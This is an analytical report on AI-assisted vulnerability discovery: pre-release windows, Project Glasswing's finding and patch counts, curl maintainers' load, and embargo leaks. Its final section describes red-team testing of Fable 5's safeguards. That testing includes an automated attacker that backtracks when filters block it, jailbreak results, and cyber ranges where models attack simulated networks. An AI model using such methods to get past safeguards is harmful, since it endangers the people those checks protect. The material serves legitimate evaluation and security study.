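*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a Stackelberg game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move first and the others respond to it.

The laboratory moves first by choosing a window, the number of weeks when only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also impose an embargo, which withholds the model from both sides.

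The defender and the attacker then play for up to 48 weekly rounds over one to three software flaws. In each round, both choose one action at the same time. The defender can look for a flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it. The attacker can look for a flaw, build an exploit or use one it already has. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also try to build an exploit from the patch. Shipping always works. Finding, building and testing succeed with a probability that depends on the generation of the player's model, and a player who fails can try again the next week.

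An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. Each use costs the defender one unit of damage, multiplied by the share of users who have not installed a patch, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. After a patch ships, about 11% of users install it each week, so after nine weeks everyone has it. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backward from the final week to find what the defender can expect under each window. The laboratory then picks the window that gives it the highest payoff:

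laboratory's payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld from the attacker)

The defender's welfare is a negative number: the expected damage, plus a small cost for each action it takes.

A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. At the paper's rates for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs 1/0.31 weeks to find a flaw and 1/0.26 to build an exploit, or about 7 weeks in total. A defender needs 1/0.31 weeks to find the flaw, 1/0.31 to write a patch, 1/0.37 to test it and one week to ship it, or about 10 in total. If both have the model, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes about 12 weeks to prepare, and the patch ships first.

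Landolt and colleagues compared five successive models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. When the attacker and defender had the same model, the defender's welfare hardly changed across the series, from −13.79 to −13.22, while the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. Better models speed up both sides, but users don't install patches any faster, so an attacker who is ready sooner has more weeks to do damage.

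In the paper's account, the attacker is ready before the defender ships because the defender has more tasks. But at GPT-4o's rates, the same calculation has the defender finishing first, in 35 weeks against the attacker's 39. The attacker finishes first with later models because its weakest skill improves fastest. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of building an exploit rises from 0.14 to 0.26, while the chance of writing a patch rises only from 0.24 to 0.31. Sharing a better model equally is therefore worst for defenders when the improvement favours attack.

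To test how much the answer depended on uncertain inputs, the authors drew 150 random sets of success rates for each of the four steps from one model to the next. A pre-release was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, with the highest share for the step to Mythos Preview. For that step, the median window was 12 weeks with one flaw. With two flaws, as in the main calculation, the best window was 24 weeks (168 days), much longer than the 63 days that Glasswing's first partners had before Fable 5.

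Part of this result follows from the rules, because holding the attacker back while leaving the defender alone can hardly hurt the defender. The question is whether the gain exceeds the loss from delay. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that loss, so they set it at 0.05 units of damage a week, within the range where the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. For the step to Mythos Preview, pre-release remained best at every value they examined, although the length of the window changed. The calculation is much stronger evidence for giving defenders a head start than for any particular number of days.

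#### Estimates from a panel of language models

Nobody can directly observe the chance that a model-assisted attacker will build an exploit in a given week, so Landolt and colleagues estimated it by giving one language model, GPT-5.1, five roles: a defensive specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, the model estimated weekly probabilities from the results of attack and defence benchmarks, data on how quickly exploits follow patches, and developers' reports on their own models. It gave a confidence level and a reason for each estimate. Landolt and colleagues used the averages as the success rates and the spread between roles to set the range for the random draws.

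The method lets anyone see the evidence and repeat the exercise, and the authors cite research in which panels of language models came close to human accuracy in forecasting. But one model played all five roles, so the five sets of estimates come from the same training and probably share many of the same mistakes. Their disagreement is therefore likely to understate the real uncertainty. The draws also varied each rate separately, which leaves out the possibility that the panel overrated all of the defender's skills together. The 80% to 95% is the share of cases in which pre-release wins if the panel is about right and the rules of the game represent the world fairly, not the probability that pre-release is the best policy.

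Converting a benchmark score into a weekly probability is the weakest step. The panel gave someone with Mythos Preview a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a week. According to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026), Calif found a serious flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, in about an hour and had a working exploit two hours later. The work cost less than $200. This result may not be typical, because Calif's researchers are skilled, they used a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, and nobody publishes failed searches. But the gap between hours and weeks is wide enough to matter, particularly if attackers can work that fast.

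The nine-week figure for installation has a firmer source, an industry report that puts the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. (It matches the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 only by coincidence.) But some fixes take longer than average, while in the game everyone is protected after nine weeks. When the PHP flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations online ran versions that no longer had active support (Tom's Hardware, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 2026), and many of those servers will never get the patch.

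The game also leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. A single defender represents all defenders, whereas Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. No rival laboratory can end the window early, and nobody leaks or steals the model. There are at most three flaws, so a queue of hundreds cannot form. Some simplifications favour the attacker, who bears no costs and cares only about doing damage. The paper's tests of which inputs matter most are still useful. The speed of testing and writing patches had the largest effect on the defender's welfare, so a programme that helps partners with those steps may achieve more than one that only helps them find flaws.

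### Whose software matters most

Some of the most important code is maintained by people who are badly placed to be pre-release partners. Most of the web depends on PHP, but Tom's Hardware reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Even if the developer of a new model offers such a group free access, the group might have nobody with time to use it.

Supporters of a short list can reply that others can search the code for its maintainers. Glasswing's rules allowed this, and Calif, an outside firm, did it for PHP. But the reports still go to the same few maintainers.

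PHP's maintainers had also known about the underlying problem for two years. They did not at first consider it urgent, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. Calif added proof that an attacker could use it to take over a server. A partner programme may often be most useful in the same way, by giving maintainers a reason to fix something they had put off.

Fixing software at its source does not fix every copy in use. Java's maintainers, for example, published a fix for Calif's flaw on 17 November, but each company that distributes its own version of Java ships the fix on its own schedule, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* explains. Other companies' applications and devices also contain copies of Java, which an ordinary software inventory may miss. A list of the largest suppliers covers only the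 companies at the start of this distribution process.

### Keeping the model and the flaws secret

Bloomberg reported an intrusion on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's summary, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group from a private Discord channel got in using the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, along with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. The group reportedly built simple websites and attacked nobody. Anthropic said it was investigating, and there was no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The breach is unconfirmed, but if the report is right, the intrusion could have happened even if Anthropic had vetted every partner perfectly.

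Partners' findings can leak too. Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that they can prepare to detect attacks. In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in the Windows remote desktop feature appeared online within days of the patch, and Microsoft recognised information in the code that it had shared with members. It expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In July 2025, after attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, Bloomberg reported that the company was investigating whether information had leaked from the programme again. The report did not establish that it had, but Microsoft later reduced what it gave some Chinese members.

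In autumn 2026 two embargoes on flaws that Calif had found with AI failed within a month of each other. An embargo is an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to say nothing until a set time. The PHP Foundation had planned to release its fix on 22 October, and had sent it in advance to companies that package PHP for their users. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the sequence, largely from the foundation's own account:

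- On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, without technical details.
- At 19:30 UTC, the foundation announced the coming fix and brought it forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October.
- About half an hour later, Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
- At 07:41 on 21 October, Chainguard, a software security company, released packages containing the fix, more than six hours early.

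A consultant who posted the catalogue numbers on a forum apologised and said a contact had denied there was any embargo, having heard the same from someone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted other researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not just customers. The foundation replied that attackers could now study the fix while most users still had no access to it, as Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports.

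At least one outsider may have known about the flaws earlier. Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit them on 17 October against one of its honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not know how the attacker had got the information. A leak or independent discovery could explain it.

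The broken embargo probably did less harm than slow installation. By the official release, more than 100 internet addresses had sent traffic from tools named after the flaws to websites that Fastly protects, though some such tools were labelled as defensive. Three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, ITPro reported, partly because the exploit is hard to use on real systems. The earliest campaigns that Check Point, a security company, found against its own products were on 30 October, nine days after the fix became public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

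Calif's Java flaw, known as Java4Shell, leaked next. Calif had warned Google, Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries before the flaw became public, Mediasat reports, citing the New York Times. On 17 November, according to Hackaday, Calif said that the flaw had leaked and that it was publishing early, and the fixes came out that afternoon. Part of the secret was already public. A security specialist quoted in Cybersecurity360's *Java4Shell* (2026) said that someone had publicly proposed the fix in September, and that the proposal stayed visible for almost two months until the project closed it without adopting it. No one had reported attacks by 18 November.

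Neither embargo was part of a pre-release partner programme, but partners who find flaws in shared software have to rely on the same kind of agreement. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, from Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, blames the failure on people who treat early knowledge as a marketing asset. The rules for handling that knowledge aren't legally binding, and they work only while everyone is willing to follow them. A developer can strengthen them by contract and remove a partner who leaks information.

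A head start can help even if secrecy is imperfect. A leaked flaw endangers the users of one piece of software, and its maintainers can rush out a fix, as PHP's did. A stolen login to the model is more serious, because the thief can look for new flaws until the developer notices and closes the account. A stolen copy of the model's weights would be worse still, because the developer could never withdraw it. It therefore makes sense to guard the model more tightly than the findings, and to plan for some findings to leak.

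### The cost of waiting

Much of the harm from delay falls on organisations outside the programme. They cannot use the model to check their own systems, so they are less prepared if an attacker gets an equally capable one. Everyone also goes without the model's ordinary uses, from programming to research. The developer loses sales, which gives it a reason to end the window too soon. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the best window for a laboratory may be shorter than the best one for society.

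The delay can also prevent only some breaches, because software flaws are just one way into a computer system. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and Mandiant's, in which the share was 33% of investigations that identified a way in. Stolen passwords and deceptive emails account for many of the others. Cheaper exploits could raise the share that comes from flaws, but even a perfect head start would leave attackers with other methods.

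A developer can reduce what users lose during the delay by putting only the riskiest skills behind filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This works only as well as the filters do. Once the competing model GPT-5.5 was public, people without Mythos Preview had a substitute that was nearly as good on at least one test, so withholding Mythos Preview deprived them of less but also protected them less.

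The developer can also get more out of a short delay by paying for more reviewers. In the invented example, doubling the number of reviewers saved as many flaws as 15 more days of secrecy would have. The extra days would burden people outside the programme, whereas the developer could pay for the reviewers itself.

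## What partners have found and what has been fixed

Project Glasswing's results come from partners scanning their own code and Anthropic scanning open-source software. Partners mostly keep the details private, so outsiders know about their results chiefly from totals and examples that Anthropic published in May 2026. For its own scans, Anthropic publishes running counts of flaws found, reports sent and patches that followed.

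### Partners' own code

On 22 May Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. After a month, most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

It is unclear how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners found. Anthropic credits the total to itself and its partners in one place, and to the partners alone in another. If the joint credit is accurate, up to 6,202 of the flaws could come from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, and most of those 6,202 have not been checked. Anthropic also doesn't say who rated the flaws the partners found as serious, or how many of them the partners had fixed.

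The figures for single companies are more informative. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do, but Anthropic does not report either rate.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, a Swedish trade-press report from etn.se, lists 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An earlier two-week search with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22. The newer model probably accounts for much of the increase, but Mozilla also had a good system for using it, which few organisations have ready when a new model arrives. Pesoli and colleagues describe how Mozilla built on its existing tools for feeding a browser large numbers of odd inputs, ran many tests in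 parallel, removed duplicates, and connected the results to its normal process for checking and releasing patches.

Other partners' patches suggest that these companies both found and fixed more flaws. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, Microsoft expected its number of patches to keep rising, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster, according to Anthropic. Repair rates can't be calculated because nobody has published how many flaws these companies found and left open.

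OpenAI has used a comparable tool on its own code and outside partners' code. *Introducing Aardvark* describes the tool, an agent since renamed Codex Security, which tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment and then attaches a patch for a person to review. OpenAI reported "meaningful vulnerabilities" in its own code but did not give a number.

### From 6,202 flaws to 75 patches

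By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Much smaller numbers had reached the later stages:

| Serious open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, almost all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
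| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic projected from a partial check that the model had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. People had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 suspected flaws, and 1,094 of those (62.4%) were real and serious. If the same share holds for all 6,202, the total is about 3,870.

The projection assumes that the unchecked flaws are as likely to be real as the checked ones. If reviewers began with the most convincing, the true total is lower. The projection also depends on the security firms' judgment of which flaws are serious, and the software's maintainers may disagree. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, while the maintainers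 rated 51.3% as serious.

The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers, at their request, with only the model's own severity rating, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, which is more than maintainers had received. Maintainers had patched 14% of the reported flaws.

### How many flaws have maintainers repaired?

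By 2 November maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, counting all severities. Anthropic also keeps a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match it. The ledger had 7,349 entries, 217 of them labelled "fixed".

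VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the 217. Anthropic's headline count is the 629. The repair rate depends on which of these one uses and on what one divides it by:

| Divided by | 629 patched | 217 marked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 7,349 ledger entries | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| 5,087 reports to maintainers | 12.4% | 4.3% |

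The right basis for judging how well maintainers are keeping up is the reports they received, of which they had patched about one in eight. Candidates are a poor basis because most were unknown to maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any checking. Ledger entries are also a poor basis because they include 193 that Anthropic had yet to report, 419 that it had withdrawn, and 1,654 duplicates. (VulnCheck gives 1,670 duplicates in one place, but only 1,654 makes the entries add up to 7,349.)

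The difference between 629 and 217 probably comes from the timing of the labels. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix has landed, but reveals which project an entry concerns only after the disclosure period ends. If it adds the "fixed" label at that point, recently patched flaws would still appear as merely reported. The gap has existed since the ledger opened in May, when VulnCheck found only 27 entries marked fixed:

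| | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed, in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about 3. Recent reports may still get patches, but they explain only part of the gap. Maintainers already had 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, which is very unlikely, only 39% of them would have been patched after more than five months.

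Some reports will never lead to a patch. For example, a maintainer may reasonably leave a real bug unfixed if attackers can't normally reach the code it's in.

Press reports have misstated several of these figures. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrote that maintainers had received "almost 13%" of 5,276 valid flaws, or 4,866. In fact, 4,866 is 92% of the 5,276 and 13% of all 37,966 candidates. The article also says that less than 0.5% were fixed, but 217 out of 37,966 is 0.57%. It treats all 5,276 as validated, though Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports without an outside check. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gave 281 as the number of projects scanned by May, but that was the number whose maintainers had received reports.

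### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity argues that Glasswing has overwhelmed maintainers with findings of little value. He notes that between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates while the number marked fixed rose by only 15. In the same period, however, the number listed as patched on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, so repairs were slow but had not stalled. Garrity had noticed the mismatch between the two counts in September and suspected careless record-keeping.

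He also treats the jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. But in Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A flaw that others already knew about would usually be listed as "withdrawn".

The duplicates still reflect poorly on Anthropic, because it had already sent many of them to maintainers. In October it said it had given maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. In November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, it counted 3,225. Maintainers may therefore have received well over a thousand reports that repeated others or that Anthropic later withdrew.

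VulnCheck's doubts about the 94.2% "true positive rate" are fair. The rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the candidates, and its true positives include duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. It is evidence that the bugs exist, but it doesn't show whether they are new or worth a maintainer's time.

VulnCheck also counted 442 entries in the CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two of the flaws. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let people without an account read its database. Garrity takes the low number as evidence that the flaws were of little use to attackers. But the number would also be low if patches arrived before attackers knew about the flaws, so it is weak evidence either way.

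Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so benefits if its count is seen as the better one, and that Anthropic's ledger leaves out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their own products. Cornelißen also has a product to promote, a smaller AI search for flaws in open-source code that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The projects and flaws differ from Anthropic's, but the gap between 80% and Anthropic's 12.4% is large enough to suggest that checking findings first and sending fewer reports helps get flaws fixed.

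### The shortage of reviewers

Reviewers are far behind the model. Between May and November, outside firms checked about 27 of Anthropic's findings a day. At that pace they would need more than three years to check the 31,590 candidates still waiting in November, even if Anthropic stopped scanning.

The company responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced on 8 October. Projects that sign up get the model's reports without human review, usually with instructions for reproducing each flaw and sometimes with a patch. Maintainers no longer wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but they have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* therefore recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects can pause the reports, and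 Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) notes that unchecked findings have no 90-day deadline.

In a trial of an early version, penetration testers examined 97 findings that it had rated serious, from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said a report with a working exploit is especially useful because an engineer can verify it right away.

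### How curl judged the reports

Results were more mixed for curl, a program and library for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that it has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. The project publishes its verdicts on the reports it receives, so outsiders can compare the model's findings with the maintainers' assessments.

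| | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed, all low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |

The May report had called its five findings "confirmed". Three of them described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

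VulnCheck wrote about the November batch before curl's team had finished assessing it. Of the 34 reports published by then, the team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), published nine days later, gives a final count of only five accepted vulnerabilities among 45 reports, although 41 of the reports (91%) had pointed to a real problem. That share is close to the 94.2% that Anthropic claims for its findings in general, so curl's experience supports Anthropic's rate as a measure of real bugs, but it also shows that few of those bugs may be security flaws.

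Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but labelled flaws as vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it accepts. Anthropic itself had rated 44 of the flaws low severity and one medium. One report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thinks it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

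Counting reports also misses that one find mattered much more than the rest. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner before its public launch, reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. In some circumstances, curl kept using memory after releasing it. A malicious server could exploit this during a file upload to run its own code on the uploader's machine. The attack needed an upload of about the right size, knowledge of the victim's system and a favourable arrangement of memory, so a crash was much more likely. The curl team still rated the flaw high, in its first published notice with that rating since October 2023. As Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se, the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and cut two weeks from their release schedule to get the fix out in October.

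A programme that finds one such flaw among fifty reports may well be worth having, especially for software in billions of devices, although the maintainers still have to read all fifty.

### The load on maintainers

By late May curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Somebody has to verify each report and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real, they also have to write a patch, work out which versions are affected, and draft a public notice. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that he was working more than ever, might have to cut his hours, and was worried about his colleagues.

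Better reports have not solved this. A year earlier, maintainers complained about false reports that people had generated with AI. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that these had practically disappeared since the spring. But a correct report leads to more work than a false one, which can be quick to dismiss. The reports are also often hundreds of lines long, and the models still don't reliably distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities. In November some of the scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks after the batch arrived.

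Glasswing is only part of the cause. Curl's reports come from many researchers using many models, and by October every report it received involved AI in some way. Still, Anthropic acknowledged in May that it was adding to an overloaded system and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through reports. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argued in June that efforts to find flaws are likely to fail if they ignore whether projects are healthy enough to respond.

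The number of reports has led curl to end the period of secrecy that coordinated disclosure is meant to provide for low- and medium-severity flaws. In the summer the team took a rest and delayed a release by two weeks, according to daniel.haxx.se. Since 26 October it has asked people to report these flaws in public, where volunteers can help to assess and fix them. Attackers can read the reports too, and Stenberg admits on daniel.haxx.se that this gives them a slightly longer opportunity, which he regards as unavoidable.

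### What others would have found anyway

How much Glasswing added depends on which of the flaws it found defenders would have missed without it. Curl offers some evidence. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, other AI tools, including Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than those tools had, and called the excitement about it mostly marketing. But he was judging one scan of an unusually well-tested program, whose easier bugs had already been fixed with the earlier tools' help. The September flaw is a reason to doubt that he would draw quite the same conclusion about Anthropic's later scans.

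The curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 when its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog (daniel.haxx.se) about rewriting curl in another programming language. In his posts, he attributes seven of them to Mythos Preview and OSS Scanner. He wrote that somebody else would probably have found and reported the November batch if curl hadn't asked for the scan.

The Firefox figures suggest something similar, though less clearly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with a record of 31 the year before, according to etn.se. If those include all 271 from Mythos Preview, the other 152 are still nearly five times the old record. Some of the 152 may have come from Mozilla's other work with Anthropic's models.

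In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers also used it with the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says this difference is largely because businesses can fix their own code directly, while open-source repairs usually go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Some organisations may therefore benefit more from an older model and control of their own code than from early access to a newer model.

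Finding a flaw before somebody else would have can still matter if it leads to an earlier patch, but delays in reporting waste that advantage. By September, Garrity had identified 18 flaws listed in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

The results also leave out software that nobody in the programme scanned. Even curl, a well-known project, had trouble getting access. Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but he was still waiting weeks later, and someone who already had the model ran the scan for him. A small supplier of hospital software would have been much less likely to find such a volunteer.

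## What red-team exercises show and miss

Glasswing's partners used a model to examine software, whereas testers in a red-team exercise examine the model itself, usually before its developer decides how widely to release it. The developer commissions or agrees to the exercise and settles with the testers in advance what they should try to make the model do, how long they have, how much access they get, and who will read their report. The full report normally goes to the developer in confidence, and everyone else gets a summary or nothing.

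### Ability and safeguards

Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and leave them on to test whether anyone can get past them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, describes a test that the company ran with and without safeguards. The model had up to 300 turns to build an exploit for each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Without safeguards, it exploited more than half of them to run code of its choosing. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually done some work by then.

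To test the safeguards alone, Anthropic picked tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. If a tester could not get Fable 5 to do one of them, the safeguards were probably the reason. But these tasks don't test the safeguards against anything that only the newest model can do.

Developers use their own staff, contractors and government institutes for red-teaming. A developer's own team knows the safeguards best. Before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic's team built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests. The attacker could take 400 turns on a task and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever a filter blocked it. Anthropic reports that the attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short tasks, Opus 4.8 57% and Fable 5 5%. But the same company designed the safeguards, chose the tasks and wanted to launch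 the product. Contractors are more independent, though the developer pays them. Government institutes don't rely on the developer's money but still need its permission to use an unreleased model.

### Measuring ability on a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview with its safeguards out of the picture. It began with short puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, and no model had solved any before April 2025. A real attack links dozens of such steps, however, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. It ran the range called "The Last Ones" like this:

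1. AISI set up a small, vulnerable company network. It divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first survey to complete takeover, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours for all of them.
2. It gave the model access to the network and told it to attack.
3. The model worked alone until it had taken over the network or used up 100 million tokens.
4. AISI counted the steps completed and started again, for ten runs in total.

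Across the ten runs, including the three it completed, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system. The results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and, for Mythos 5, from findings that AISI gave Anthropic:

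| Complete attacks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos 5, early versions | 6 of 10 | None |

An exercise tests one version of a model, and the developer may keep training it afterwards. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, about 37% of comparisons with nine successes in total would still show a gap of three or more. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the newer version is really better. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave partners the newer version, so AISI's first results probably understated what the partners' model could do.

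Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 is also about level with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

A completed range shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. But the ranges have no defenders who respond and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has since built a harder range, "Doing Life", with anti-virus software on every machine and other basic protections. No model has finished it, but the best reached step 21 of 23.

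A failure is harder to interpret than a success. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure didn't show what it could do to industrial equipment. It was also still improving on the ranges near the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens.

### The testing of Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 only 18 days after calling every company's safeguards, including its own, too weak for such a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. Meanwhile, its own testers, the US government, AISI and several private organisations attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive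 to suspend access to Fable 5*, but none of them found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic wrote realistic tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. It gave some of them to contractors, who tried to get a model to complete every step. The contractors mostly worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. AISI and one partner that Anthropic does not name had access to the final launch safeguards and chose their own tests.

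| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, several steps of some longer attacks, but no reliable complete one |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak; about five more on another method | One working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
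| ALICE | Not stated | Uneven blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

AISI and the unnamed partner got opposite results when they tested the same safeguards with single questions. The partner used publicly available jailbreaks, which Anthropic had presumably prepared for, while AISI's staff developed their own. Testing with known jailbreaks therefore gives little warning of what a skilled newcomer might invent.

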